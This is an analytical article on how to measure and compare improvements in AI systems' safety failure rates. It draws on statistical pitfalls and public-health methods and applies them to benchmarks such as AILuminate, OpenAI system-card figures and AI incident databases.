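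OpenAI says that its tests for sensitive situations are typically very long conversations in which earlier replies contain undesired behaviour from past models. The new model has to recover from another model's mistakes, which is useful to test but is not the same as avoiding those mistakes in the first place.

Later results from the mental-health test show why a single comparison is not enough. In OpenAI's November figures, the failure rate rose from 5.6% for the October version to 11.7% for GPT-5.1 Instant. Early measurements from actual use suggested a slight improvement instead, but with low statistical confidence.

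In the same document, an unchanged model also seems to improve. In October, OpenAI reported that the August version of GPT-5 failed 49.3% of the emotional-reliance test. In November, it reported 31.2% for the same version, an apparent reduction of 37%. The most likely explanation is a change in the prompts or the judge, because OpenAI had warned that the new tests might change. Comparing GPT-5.1 Instant's 5.5% with the August model's October result gives a reduction of 89%, while using November results for both models gives 82%.

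For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added a comparison that avoids most of these problems. It sampled ordinary conversations with GPT-5.5, without selecting for failures, and had both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the final reply. On average, both models gave disallowed replies about equally often. Only two categories changed significantly. Disallowed sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and disallowed responses about mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI did not correct for testing several categories, so one of these changes could easily be due to chance.

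The conversations in that comparison all came from users of the old model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a more balanced comparison on coding tasks, in which both models continued each task from past work by either GPT-5.4 or a nearly finished version of GPT-5.5. Severe misbehaviour occurred in 0.01% of cases for each model. The same card measures factual accuracy only on conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as wrong. GPT-5.5's responses there contained a factual error 3% less often than its predecessor's, but the difference may not be the same for ordinary users because of how the conversations were selected.

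### Why change and baseline are correlated

Across many systems, the baseline failure rate and the measured improvement will usually be related, because improvement is calculated from the baseline. If a system's baseline is measured one percentage point too high, its absolute reduction will also be one point too large. Chance errors alone therefore make systems with high baselines appear to improve more.

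The size of the effect depends on r, the correlation between the first and second results across systems. If results are equally spread out at both dates, then

correlation between baseline and absolute reduction = √((1 − r) / 2)

For two columns of unrelated random numbers, r is zero and the formula gives 0.71. It gives 0.5 when r is 0.5, and 0.22 when r is 0.9. The formula also applies to relative reductions if the analyst uses logarithms of the failure rates.

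Errors in the baseline can't explain Easterly's finding, which strengthens it. Such errors would make countries that start with high mortality appear to improve more, but he found that these countries improved less in percentage terms.

The statistician Oldham suggested in 1962 comparing the change with the average of the two results instead of the first one. If the results are equally spread out at both dates, chance then produces no correlation between the change and the average. AI testers can also test each system twice at the start, which demographers can rarely do. They can use one result to classify the system as high or low and the other to calculate its improvement, so an unlucky result in the test used for classification doesn't affect the calculated improvement.

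### Change scores, adjustment and Lord's paradox

There are two common ways to compare improvement between groups with different baselines. One is to compare average changes. The other is to use regression to predict the later rate from the baseline, and then ask whether the groups differ among systems that started at the same rate:

- change score: later rate − baseline = a + d × group
- adjusted for baseline: later rate = a + b × baseline + d × group

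Here "group" is 0 for one developer's systems and 1 for the other's, d is the difference between the developers, and a is a constant. The two methods are the same if b is 1, but they can disagree when b is below 1, as it usually is because of regression to the mean.

The psychologist Frederic Lord described an extreme case in 1967. A university wants to know whether its dining hall food affects men and women differently, so it weighs students in September and again in June. Neither the men's average weight nor the women's has changed. Two statisticians analyze the data, and both calculate correctly. One concludes that the diet did not affect the two sexes differently. The other compares men and women who weighed the same in September and finds that the men were heavier in June.

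The paradox arises just as easily with AI developers. Suppose developers P and Q each have many systems, whose failure rates rise and fall from year to year around a stable average:

| | Developer P | Developer Q |
|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate, first year | 30% | 10% |
| Average failure rate, second year | 30% | 10% |
| Average change | none | none |
| Average second-year rate of systems that started at 20% | 25% | 15% |

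The last row assumes that half of any deviation from the developer's own average persists, so b is 0.5. A starting failure rate of 20% was unusually low for P and unusually high for Q, and systems that started there moved back towards their developer's average. The change scores show no difference between the developers, but the adjusted comparison puts Q ahead by 10 percentage points.

Holland and Rubin argued in 1983 that either statistician could be right, depending on what one assumes would have happened to the same students on a different diet. The data can't test that assumption because everyone in Lord's example ate the same food. For P and Q, the change scores are right if each developer's average would otherwise have stayed the same. The adjusted comparison is right if systems with the same baseline would otherwise have had the same later rate, whoever made them. The second assumption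 seems unlikely when developers have such different records.

A developer testing a safety method can avoid the paradox by assigning the method at random to half of a set of similar systems. The two halves then have the same average baseline, apart from chance differences, so both calculations estimate the same effect. Adjusting for the baseline usually gives a more precise estimate. Nobody can assign systems to developers at random, so this doesn't help with P and Q.

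Adjustment also works less well when the baseline is measured with noise. Suppose several systems have true failure rates around 2%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points between them. Testing each system on 1,000 prompts adds sampling error with a standard deviation of about 0.44 points. Even if every system's true rate stayed the same, so that b should be 1, the regression estimate would be about 0.56. The analyst would then adjust for only part of the real difference between the systems' baselines.

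### Performance against expectation

Another approach is to predict a system's improvement from its starting point and what others achieved, then judge the system by the difference between its actual and predicted improvement. Verguet and Jamison (2014), in *Estimates of performance in the rate of decline of under-five mortality*, did this for 113 countries from 1970 to 2010. They predicted each country's rate of decline in each decade from its income, women's education, its location and the decade, and defined performance as the actual rate minus the predicted rate. Costa Rica performed best in the 1970s and Turkey in the 2000s. Countries that performed well on the rate of decline were not usually the ones that performed well on the level of mortality.

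Cohen and colleagues set each country a minimum target for 2010, equal to the mortality expected from its trend in the 1990s and its economic growth. Eritrea's mortality that year was 69.8 deaths per 1,000 births, above the 64.3 needed to be on track for the global goal but below its minimum target of 71.4. In sub-Saharan Africa, 18 of 45 countries met their minimum target, compared with 12 on track for the global goal.

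A target based on a country's own past is easier to meet after a bad decade. If Lange and Klasen are right about regression to the mean, some of the 18 countries met their targets because the 1990s had been unusually bad for them and recovery was likely. An AI developer with a bad record would get the same advantage from a target based on its own trend.

The factors that the model adjusts for also matter. Cohen and colleagues left health policy out of the minimum target, so a government got no allowance for failing to vaccinate children. A second, "fast-track" target assumed that each country had matched the best progress in its region on vaccination, clean water, schooling and similar factors, and only 20% of countries met it. Anyone building a model for AI should likewise be careful about adjusting for what a developer spends on safety. The adjustment would help show whether the money was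 well spent, but it would also set a lower target for a developer that spent very little.

For Systems A and B, an analyst would need to know the usual yearly improvement from baselines of 40% and 2%. The following table uses two invented sets of figures:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Actual later rate | 20% | 0.8% |
| Usual yearly fall, first set | 55% | 30% |
| Expected later rate | 18% | 0.98% |
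| Failures compared with expectation | 11% more | 18% fewer |
| Usual yearly fall, second set | 45% | 40% |
| Expected later rate | 22% | 0.72% |
| Failures compared with expectation | 9% fewer | 11% more |

B did better than expected by the first set of figures and A by the second, although their own results are the same in both. The verdicts differ only because the other systems in the comparison differ. A developer could therefore beat expectations merely because the rest of the industry was making little progress. Ogbuoji and colleagues warn that a large decline from a high level can still leave a country with an unacceptable number of deaths, and the same caution applies to AI failures. They treat rates of decline as a supplement to mortality levels, not a replacement.

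### Whether enough comparable AI systems exist

Demographers can fit these models because they have the same measure for over a hundred countries across several decades. Lange and Klasen's main regression used 1,020 pairs of successive rates. Nothing similar exists for AI safety. The study of robotic health attendants tested 72 models on one set of instructions, but it measured how safe each model was, not how much each developer had improved from a given baseline. Some of those models are successive releases from one family, so an analyst could extract a smaller number of before-and-after pairs.

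OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card gives scores for seven models in eight categories on the same tests. This provides a few dozen pairs, but they all come from one company, and many of the failure rates are so low that the changes could be mostly chance. OpenAI warns against adding scores from its older documents to the series, because its policies, judges and test sets have changed. AI models also share methods and training data far more than countries share health systems, so 30 pairs of models provide less independent information than 30 countries.

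Even a large number of systems would not make the predictions precise, because most of the uncertainty comes from how much individual systems vary. Suppose an analyst fits a model to 20 pairs, and actual failure rates typically differ from the predicted ones by a factor of about 1.6. For a new system with an expected rate of 1%, the 95% range would run from about 0.3% to 2.9%. With 100 pairs, it would still run from about 0.4% to 2.7%. The differences of 9% to 18% in the table would be far too small to count as good or bad performance.

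This kind of model might still identify extreme cases, such as a developer whose failure rate stays at 10% while others starting from the same rate reach 1%. The most practical way to build one would be to run many generations of open-weight models on one new set of prompts, since anyone who downloaded the old versions can still test them. The resulting expectations would describe open-weight developers, and an analyst would need separate evidence before applying them to companies that keep their models private.

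## Whether the gap between two systems narrows or widens

Whether System A is catching up with System B depends on how the gap is measured. A's failure rate fell from 40% to 20%, while B's fell from 2% to 0.8%. The difference between them roughly halved, from 38 percentage points to 19.2, but A went from failing 20 times as often as B to failing 25 times as often.

| | Start | End | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
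| Absolute gap (A's failure rate minus B's) | 38 points | 19.2 points | narrower |
| Ratio of failure rates (A/B) | 20 | 25 | wider |
| Ratio of success rates (B/A) | 1.63 | 1.24 | narrower |
| Ratio of odds of failure (A/B) | 32.7 | 31.0 | slightly narrower |

The last two rows are there because a ratio depends on whether one counts failures or successes, while the odds ratio does not.

A gap between two systems means little unless both are tested on the same date. A's later test came after one year and B's after two, so the table is accurate only if A stayed at 20% during the second year. If A had halved its failure rate again to 10%, the absolute gap would be 9.2 points, the ratio of failure rates would be 12.5, and A would be catching up on every measure.

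Sampling error also makes the change in the ratio less certain than the change in the absolute gap. With 1,000 prompts per test, the range for the absolute gap went from 35–41 points to 17–22, so the gap clearly fell. The range for the ratio of failure rates went from 13–31 to 12–50, so the ratio may not have widened.

### Conditions for each result

As long as both systems improve and A still fails more often than B:

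- the absolute gap narrows if A has the larger absolute reduction
- the ratio of failure rates widens if B has the larger relative reduction
- the ratio of success rates narrows if A's successes rise by the larger percentage
- the ratio of odds narrows if A's odds of failure fall by the larger percentage.

Because an absolute reduction is the relative reduction times the baseline, the absolute gap narrows while the ratio of failure rates widens whenever

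1 < (B's relative reduction / A's relative reduction) < (A's baseline / B's baseline)

Here the middle term is 60%/50%, or 1.2, and the right-hand term is 20. The absolute gap would have widened only if B's percentage improvement had been more than 20 times A's, for example 60% against less than 3%. When one system's failure rate starts this far above another's, almost any real progress by the worse system narrows the absolute gap. Keeping the ratio at 20 is much harder, because A would have had to match B's 60% improvement, cutting its failure rate to 16%.

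When two systems start close together, the absolute gap can widen and then narrow even though neither developer changes pace. Suppose system C starts at 10% and improves by 10% a year, while system D starts at 8% and improves by 30% a year:

| Year | C | D | Absolute gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 8% | 2.0 points | 1.3 |
| 2 | 8.1% | 3.9% | 4.2 points | 2.1 |
| 4 | 6.6% | 1.9% | 4.6 points | 3.4 |
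| 6 | 5.3% | 0.9% | 4.4 points | 5.6 |
| 8 | 4.3% | 0.5% | 3.8 points | 9.3 |

The absolute gap widens until C fails three times as often as D, then narrows, because each year D's failure rate falls by three times the percentage that C's does. An analyst who looked only at years 4 to 8 could report that C was catching up, although D was still improving faster in percentage terms.

### Gaps between rich and poor in 43 countries

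Public health researchers have the same problem when they ask whether poor people's health is catching up with rich people's. In *Using relative and absolute measures for monitoring health inequalities*, Houweling, Kunst and colleagues (2007) used household surveys from 43 low- and middle-income countries to compare the poorest 40% of each population with the richest 40% on under-five mortality, full childhood immunisation, skilled care in pregnancy and skilled help at birth. They checked whether the size of the gap depended on the country's overall level on each measure.

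The gap between two groups unavoidably depends to some extent on the overall level. If half a population is rich, half is poor and 90% of all children are immunised, the gap is largest when every rich child and 80% of poor children are immunised, so the difference can't exceed 20 percentage points and the ratio can't exceed 1.25. The maximum difference is 100 points at an overall level of 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. The ratio has no maximum at overall levels of 50% or below.

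A country's gap can therefore be small because its overall rate leaves little room for a larger one. In Niger, poor children died before the age of five at only 1.3 times the rate of rich children, but the overall rate was 303 per 1,000. Houweling and colleagues took 400 per 1,000 as a realistic maximum, so the ratio could hardly have exceeded 2. The rich-poor difference in skilled help at birth was 17 percentage points in Bangladesh and 48 in India. But only 8% of Bangladeshi births had skilled help, so the difference would have been 20 points even if all of that help had gone to the richest 40%.

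Ratios tended to be larger where the overall level was lower, even below 50%, where no limit applies, so the limits did not explain the whole pattern. For the two kinds of maternal care, the overall level explained up to 89% of the variation in the ratio, but for child mortality it explained little. Differences in percentage points tended to be largest where the overall level was intermediate. Houweling and colleagues suggest that new health services reach richer people first, which would produce large ratios early on and smaller ones later.

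Uzbekistan and Kazakhstan were exceptions to the pattern. They had fairly low child mortality for this group of countries, at 55 and 48 deaths per 1,000 births, and low ratios, at 1.15 and 1.01.

In Brazil, the relative gap between rich and poor women depended greatly on whether births with or without skilled help were counted. The poorest fifth of women were over 20 times as likely as the richest fifth to give birth without skilled help, but the richest were only 1.38 times as likely to have it. Both ratios would hold if, for example, 98.6% of the richest women and 71.4% of the poorest had skilled help. For help at birth, the two ratios ranked the 43 countries in partly reversed orders, with a correlation of −0.47, but for immunisation the correlation was +0.40.

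Houweling and colleagues recommend checking whether the population with the smaller gap could have had the larger one, given its overall level. For A and B, the average failure rate fell from 21% to 10.4%. Two systems that average 10.4% can be at most 20.8 points apart, so the original 38-point gap was no longer possible. The gap rose from 90% to 92% of the maximum possible. That share depends only on the ratio of the two failure rates, so it always moves in the same direction as the ratio. However, the average fell mainly because A improved, and it would be odd to discount A's progress just because it made a large gap impossible.

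### Whether ratios must widen as failures become rarer

In a 2000 article on race and mortality, Scanlan argued that as an adverse outcome becomes rarer, relative gaps in it are nearly certain to grow, while relative gaps in the opposite outcome shrink. If so, a rising mortality ratio is weak evidence that a society is treating its poor worse. Other researchers had preferred ratios because absolute gaps almost inevitably shrink as rates fall.

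The ratio between two systems' failure rates could grow even if the harmfulness of both falls by the same amount. In the earlier example, which modeled the harmfulness of A and B as bell curves, moving both curves down by half a standard deviation raises the ratio from 20 to 42.

On this model, A's actual fall to 20% is a shift of 0.59 standard deviations, while B's fall to 0.8% is a shift of only 0.36. If B had matched A's shift, the ratio of their failure rates would have reached about 49. Someone persuaded by Scanlan could therefore treat a widening to 25 as a sign that A was catching up. But that conclusion depends on the bell curves, which cannot be checked when a judge only labels outputs as failures or successes.

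Houweling and colleagues reply that the tendency is real but not inevitable, citing countries such as Uzbekistan and Kazakhstan. These examples show that a low ratio can coexist with fairly low mortality, but not that the ratio stayed low while mortality was falling, because the study looked at each country only once. Houweling and colleagues also cite evidence over time, which supports Scanlan more. Relative gaps in adult mortality grew in Western Europe as mortality fell between the 1980s and 1990s, and relative gaps in child mortality were stable or grew in developing countries.

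*Variations in relative health inequalities* (Eikemo, Skalická and Avendano, 2009) tested Scanlan's rule on European data and found that it held only moderately well. Across 23 countries, the correlation between the overall rate of poor health and the ratio of the rates for less and more educated people was −0.22. The correlation was −0.67 in groups where at least half reported poor health, but there was none in groups where fewer did. Mortality in ten European populations showed a similar pattern, with a strong link among age groups with high death rates and a weak, statistically insignificant one among the rest.

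This matters for AI because most failure rates of interest are well below 50%. In that range, Eikemo and colleagues' results give little reason to assume that a widening ratio merely reflects a falling overall rate. But they compared different groups of people, not successive dates, so their results are only indirect evidence about what happens as AI systems improve.

### Which kind of narrowing counts as success

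Mackenbach, a co-author of the 43-country study, argues that researchers should judge success mainly by absolute gaps because ratios are difficult to narrow. *Re-thinking health inequalities* (Mackenbach, 2020) reports that over the past decades no European country had reduced relative gaps, while some had reduced absolute ones by making sure effective treatments reached poorer people. In a comment quoted on Lifepath's *On relative and absolute inequalities*, he prefers to reduce both but advises readers to "count your blessings when only absolute inequalities go down".

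In *What should we think about widening relative inequalities in health?*, Leyland (2020) accepts a narrower absolute gap as only a partial success. Leyland argues that if a society can cut deaths by some percentage among its better-off members, it has failed unless it achieves at least the same percentage among the worse-off, who are supposed to receive the greatest effort. Leyland blames governments for not adopting measures that work and for introducing others in ways that make them impossible to evaluate.

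McCartney, Popham and colleagues (2017), in *How do trends in mortality inequalities by deprivation and education*, point out that relative gaps narrowed in both Britain and the United States before the 1980s, while overall health was improving. This is better evidence that such gaps can realistically narrow than a comparison of countries at one date would be.

Their own figures for later decades look more like Mackenbach's. They divided areas into ten groups by deprivation and estimated the difference in mortality between the two ends of the scale. For Scottish men aged 35 to 79:

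| Period | Absolute gap, deaths per 100,000 a year | Relative gap (ratio) |
|---|---|---|
| 1981–83 | 887 | 1.59 |
| 1990–92 | 962 | 1.85 |
| 2000–02 | 1,062 | 2.34 |
| 2010–12 | 879 | 2.64 |

The relative gap grew throughout, while the absolute gap grew and then shrank, much as it did for systems C and D. A politician could claim that the absolute gap has shrunk by 17% since 2000–02 or that it has barely changed since 1981–83.

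How researchers group people can matter more than whether they use a ratio or a difference. Mackenbach and co-authors reported that the relative gap for Scottish men by level of education fell by 45% between the early 1990s and the late 2000s, which fits poorly with the later claim that no country had narrowed relative gaps. McCartney and colleagues found that the relative gap by area deprivation rose by 31% over about the same period. They doubt the education figures because the British data before 2001 were limited.

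A reader's comment on the Lifepath page gives another reason to keep the ratio. Suppose the gap between more and less educated people is 10 deaths per 1,000 in two countries, but the overall death rate is 100 per 1,000 in one and 20 per 1,000 in the other. Calling the two countries equally unequal would be strange. The reader recommends looking at relative gaps alongside overall death rates, and Houweling and colleagues and Eikemo and colleagues give similar advice. Barros and Victora (2013), in *Measuring Coverage in MNCH*, report no consensus on the ideal measure and cite a review that compiled more than 15 measures.

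Leyland's argument applies to A and B only if the same percentage cut was possible for both. That is hard to know when rival companies make them, but more plausible when one developer serves two groups of users. Suppose A and B are the same chatbot in two languages. After the update, speakers of the first language encounter 20 fewer failures per 100 risky requests, a large benefit and far more than speakers of the second language gained. But the ratio shows that the developer's methods removed a smaller share of failures in the language where they were needed most.

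### How a chosen graph changes readers' judgments

Harper, King and Young (2013), in *Impact of Selective Evidence Presentation on Judgments of Health Inequality Trends*, tested whether showing only one measure of inequality affects what people conclude. They gave 40 students at McGill University ten scenarios about fictional diseases. In each scenario, the students first saw a graph of deaths in two populations before and after a health programme, and said whether the inequality between the populations had increased, decreased or stayed the same. They then saw the same graph beside a second one. For each scenario, the researchers randomly assigned half the students a second graph showing the difference between the two death rates and the other half one showing their ratio.

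Two of the scenarios had the same pattern as A and B, with a shrinking difference and a growing ratio. From the death rates alone, about a third of the answers in each group were that inequality had increased, and nearly 60% were that it had decreased. After the second graph, the groups disagreed sharply:

| Change in difference and in ratio | Answer | Share who gave it after the difference graph | Share who gave it after the ratio graph |
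|---|---|---|---|
| Difference fell, ratio rose | Increased | 25% | 70% |
| Difference constant, ratio rose | Increased | 35% | 65% |
| Difference fell, ratio constant | Stayed the same | 32.5% | 82.5% |
| Both fell | Decreased | 95% | 95% |
| Both rose | Increased | 92.5% | 92.5% |

In the first row, the 45-point difference between the groups has a 95% confidence interval of 29 to 61 points. In those scenarios, students who saw the ratio also rated the programme's success 0.9 points lower on a seven-point scale, though the interval for that effect extends almost to zero.

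The ratio graph changed many more students' minds than the difference graph. Harper and colleagues note that students who saw only the death rates already tended to judge by the difference, so the difference graph mostly confirmed what they thought. The students could see the original death rates throughout, which suggests that publishing both systems' failure rates will not by itself keep a one-sided chart from misleading readers. The sample was small and the diseases were invented, so the exact percentages may not apply to people who read safety reports professionally.

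### Grades relative to a reference system

AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the nonprofit MLCommons, builds a ratio between systems into its grades. Its official test sends a chatbot 12,000 hidden prompts in 12 categories of hazard, and automated judges decide which responses break its rules. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, explain that the grade depends mainly on the system's failure rate divided by that of a reference system:

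| Grade | Condition |
|---|---|
| Excellent | Failure rate of 0.1% or less |
| Very Good | At most 0.5 times the reference |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times the reference |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference |

MLCommons sets the reference by taking the two best-scoring "accessible" systems, meaning those with fairly open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters, and using the worse of their scores. Ghosh and colleagues expect the reference to improve over time, which would raise the standard for everyone.

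A system can therefore improve a great deal and keep its grade. Suppose that the reference fails on 2% of prompts when B does, so B starts with a ratio of 1 and a grade of Good. B then cuts its failure rate to 0.8%:

| Reference's later failure rate | B's ratio to the reference | B's grade |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (unchanged) | 0.4 | Very Good |
| 1% | 0.8 | Good |
| 0.5% | 1.6 | Fair |

B keeps its grade if the reference's failure rate halves, but drops a grade if that rate falls by three quarters. A would be Poor before and after its improvement even if the reference stayed the same, because A's ratio would fall only from 20 to 10. A would need a failure rate below 6% to reach Fair.

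The reference can also move suddenly. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 as Very Good, which means it fails at most half as often as the reference. If Gemma counts as accessible, the reference score must come from the second-best accessible system. One new small model as safe as Gemma would then at least halve the reference's failure rate, and a system that had matched the old reference would drop from Good to Fair without changing.

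The rule for choosing the reference appears not to have changed. MLCommons described it in the same words in December 2024 and September 2025, and still gave the same five grade bands in June 2026. It is harder to tell whether the models that set the reference score have changed, because the results page gives neither their names nor their failure rates. The systems listed there in September 2025 all dated from 2024, so their grades can't show how later releases compared with a changing reference.

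To guard against misreading, MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* ties every official score to a version of the benchmark, and MLCommons requires anyone who quotes a grade to give the version number and retrieval date. A reference that changes over time suits a buyer who wants to know whether a chatbot is competitive with the alternatives. To track progress, readers also need the failure rates or a second grade against the old reference.

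Another difficulty is that Ghosh and colleagues designed the automated judges to miss few violations, even if that meant many false alarms. They argue that this affects grades much less because the reference's score has the same bias. The shared bias does help, but false alarms don't cancel in a ratio. In the earlier example of a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs, true rates of 0.8% and 2% appeared as 1.7% and 2.8%. If those rates belonged to a system and its reference, the ratio would rise from 0.4 to 0.6, and the grade would drop from Very Good to Good. Even a system that never failed would score 1% with this judge, ten times the limit for Excellent.

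MLCommons has also released a draft benchmark for jailbreaks, which measures how much a system's safety worsens under attack. Here the gap is between one system's failure rates with and without attacks, and the choice of measure matters just as much. If attacks raise one system's failure rate from 2% to 10% and another's from 20% to 30%, the first looks more resilient by the difference (8 percentage points against 10) but far less resilient by the ratio (5 times against 1.5).

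## Rates of harm in use: exposure, reporting and mix of requests

A tester knows how many prompts a system received and can check every answer. Once the public is using the system, outsiders seldom know how many requests it handles, and they learn only of the failures that somebody noticed and reported. A count of incidents therefore combines three quantities:

recorded incidents = harm per use × amount of use × share of harms recorded

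Suppose System B's failure rate falls from 2% to 0.8% while its use grows fivefold and press interest doubles the share of failures that reach a database. Recorded incidents quadruple (0.4 × 5 × 2), even though each request is 60% less likely to go wrong. The count could also fall because users left or reporters lost interest.

The share of harms that get recorded can change a lot without anyone noticing. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six steps before a harm appears in a public database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI played a part, keep a record and report it, and the database then has to pick up the report and accept it as relevant. If 80% of harms get through each step, 26% end up in the database. If 90% get through each step, 53% do, so the recorded count doubles even if the number of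 harms stays the same.

### What the incident databases contain

The AI Incident Database relies on volunteers, who mostly submit news articles for human editors to review. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses language models to sort clusters of news articles. When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, the database held 1,460 incidents and the monitor held 9,218, plus 5,312 "hazards", or events that could plausibly have led to harm. The monitor groups articles over a four-day window, so later coverage of an event can appear as a separate incident.

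Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, merged these two databases with a third, the AIAAIC Repository. They removed events without harm and combined duplicates, which left 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to early September 2026. They note that the databases define an incident differently and that companies have no duty to report incidents to the public. Among the 1,901 incidents they could match to companies' filings with the US securities regulator, the companies themselves had reported fewer than 2%.

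The choice of database can affect incident counts more than any trend does. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 incidents involving children, of which 1,143 came from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. They report counts without fitting statistical models, and they list biased reporting among the main threats to their findings.

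### Two frameworks from public health

Public-health agencies have long worked with incomplete case reports, and two papers from 2026 adapt their methods to AI incidents. Both papers come from a taskforce at Arcadia Impact and share three authors, so their agreement is not independent support.

Mengesha and colleagues start with a precise question that names who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period. They then estimate harm and exposure in two periods and classify the trend:

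| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per use rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per use falling | Mitigating | Receding |

If the evidence is too weak to establish either trend, the answer is "unclassifiable".

The paper's main example is how often chatbots encourage suicide or self-harm, or fail to discourage it, when American users discuss it with them. No source records this, so the paper combines estimates of the number of users with OpenAI's figure that 0.15% of weekly users have such conversations. It takes the failure rate from OpenAI's test results for successive versions of ChatGPT.

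| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| Matches in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 | 9.6 times |
| OECD matches without duplicates and general stories | 1 | 3 | 3 times |
| Estimated relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Harmful share of relevant conversations | 60% | 33% | 0.56 times |

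According to the estimates in the last row, chatbots became 44% less likely to respond badly, but the number of bad responses grew by 1.6 million. Mengesha and colleagues classify the trend as mitigating. Anyone who looked only at the databases would conclude that chatbots had become much more dangerous.

The last row is weaker evidence than it looks. The 60% figure is probably far too high for ordinary use, because OpenAI deliberately chose difficult test conversations. The fall comes entirely from those tests, so the exercise adds information about the amount of harm but almost none about whether ChatGPT improved. It also assumes that other companies' chatbots failed as often as ChatGPT. With rough allowances for error in each estimate, the authors' own model gave "mitigating" a weight of only 59%, against 32% for "unclassifiable" and 10% for "escalating".

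The data are better for driverless cars, because US companies must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. Relevant reports rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, while estimated mileage rose from 57 million to 187 million. The rate fell by 42%, from 9.4 to about 5.5 reports per million miles.

But in June 2025, halfway through the second year, the regulator raised the threshold for reporting, after years of requiring companies to report even trivial contact (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, *Rise of the machines*). Suppose crashes occurred evenly through 2025 and the new rule halved the number reported in the second half of the year. Under the old rule, companies would then have filed about 1,360 reports, and the rate would have fallen by 23% instead of 42%.

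### Correcting for delays and checking against a fuller record

The second paper, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026), tries to identify which of six phases a type of incident has reached. The phases are, in order, no evidenced occurrence, rare occurrence, rapid expansion, "endemic" and unmitigated, "endemic" and mitigated, and rare and mitigated.

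Before classifying anything, Abraham and colleagues correct for late reports. If 60% of incidents usually reach the database within three months, and 12 have been recorded for a month that ended three months ago, the estimated total for that month is about 20 (12/0.6). Without this correction, the most recent months look safer than they were. The average delay for driverless-car incidents was 170 days. The correction assumes that delays stay the same over time, and Abraham and colleagues suggest that future models should let them vary.

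They then divide the number of incidents by exposure. For cars, they used the miles that companies reported to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which gave 39 incidents in 23.4 million miles, or 1.67 per million. The rate appeared to decline between late 2020 and late 2024 while the raw count stayed flat. They take this as a sign that growing use explains the number of incidents, but the decline was not statistically significant (p = 0.27). The rate also divides incidents from several states by miles from California alone.

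California also requires companies testing driverless cars to report every collision, which allowed a rare check on the AI Incident Database, which is based on news reports. Between January 2019 and February 2025, the monthly counts in the two sources had a correlation of only 0.12. When Abraham and colleagues applied their six phases to each series separately, the phases matched in 15% of months, compared with 10% expected by chance. In October 2023, Cruise suspended its driverless cars after one dragged a pedestrian. Its officially reported collisions fell to almost none, while the news-based count rose.

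Deepfake use has no direct measure comparable to miles driven, so Abraham and colleagues estimated exposure from the number of stars, a kind of bookmark, that eight deepfake programs had received on the code-sharing site GitHub, with each star losing half its weight every 24 months. They also adjusted for Google searches. The adjusted series of 296 incidents jumped in March 2022 and stayed high for 43 months. However, stars reflect programmers' interest in a tool rather than the number of fakes made with it, and the authors accept that their phases describe reporting relative to the availability of tools. The phase labels are also uncertain. The six-phase rules classed those 43 months as "mitigated", but the authors called them "unmitigated" because nobody had shown that any intervention reduced the risk.

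Abraham and colleagues conclude that a statistical model can't determine the phase on its own and that experts should decide, using the model as one input. In their car demonstration, they assume that companies rarely make their vehicles less safe, so changes in incidents mostly reflect changes in mileage. This may be a sensible guess, but it assumes an answer to whether a system improved.

### Direct and indirect standardisation

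Even a complete count of failures and requests can mislead if users start asking for different things. Suppose a chatbot receives two kinds of request, and both become half as likely to cause a failure:

| | Share of requests | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Risky requests | 10% → 30% | 10% → 5% |
| Ordinary requests | 90% → 70% | 0.1% → 0.05% |
| All requests | | 1.09% → 1.535% |

The overall rate rises by 41% because the share of risky requests has tripled, and these still fail 100 times as often as ordinary ones. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they compare death rates between a country with a young population and one with an old population. They use standardisation, which recalculates the rates as if both populations had the same mix of ages.

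Direct standardisation applies each period's failure rates to one fixed mix:

directly standardised rate = sum of (standard share × failure rate in that category)

With the original mix as the standard, the later rate is 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 0.05%, or 0.545%, which is half the original 1.09%. With the later mix as the standard, the rate falls from 3.07% to 1.535%. The relative reduction is 50% either way, but the absolute reduction is 0.545 percentage points on the original mix and 1.535 on the later mix.

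The two standards agree on the relative reduction only because both categories improved by the same proportion. If the failure rate for ordinary requests had instead risen from 0.1% to 0.3%, the system would look better on any mix with more than about 4% risky requests and worse on any mix with fewer. A school and a security firm could reasonably use different standards, so a developer should publish the rates for each category as well as the standardised total.

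Indirect standardisation works the other way round. It applies a fixed set of failure rates to the mix that the system actually received, which gives an expected number of failures:

standardised failure ratio = observed failures / expected failures

At the original failure rates, a million requests with the later mix would produce 30,700 failures. The system produced 15,350, so the ratio of actual to expected failures is 0.5. This method needs only the total number of failures in the later period, which helps when some categories have too few failures to give a reliable rate.

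Ratios of actual to expected failures are not strictly comparable between two systems, because each ratio depends on its own system's mix of requests. Suppose two chatbots both fail on 5% of risky requests and 0.2% of ordinary ones, and the standard rates are 10% and 0.1%. If 30% of the first chatbot's requests are risky and only 1% of the second's are, their ratios are 0.53 and 1.25. The first looks much safer than the standard and the second looks more dangerous, although both fail at the same rate on each type of request.

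### Kitagawa's decomposition

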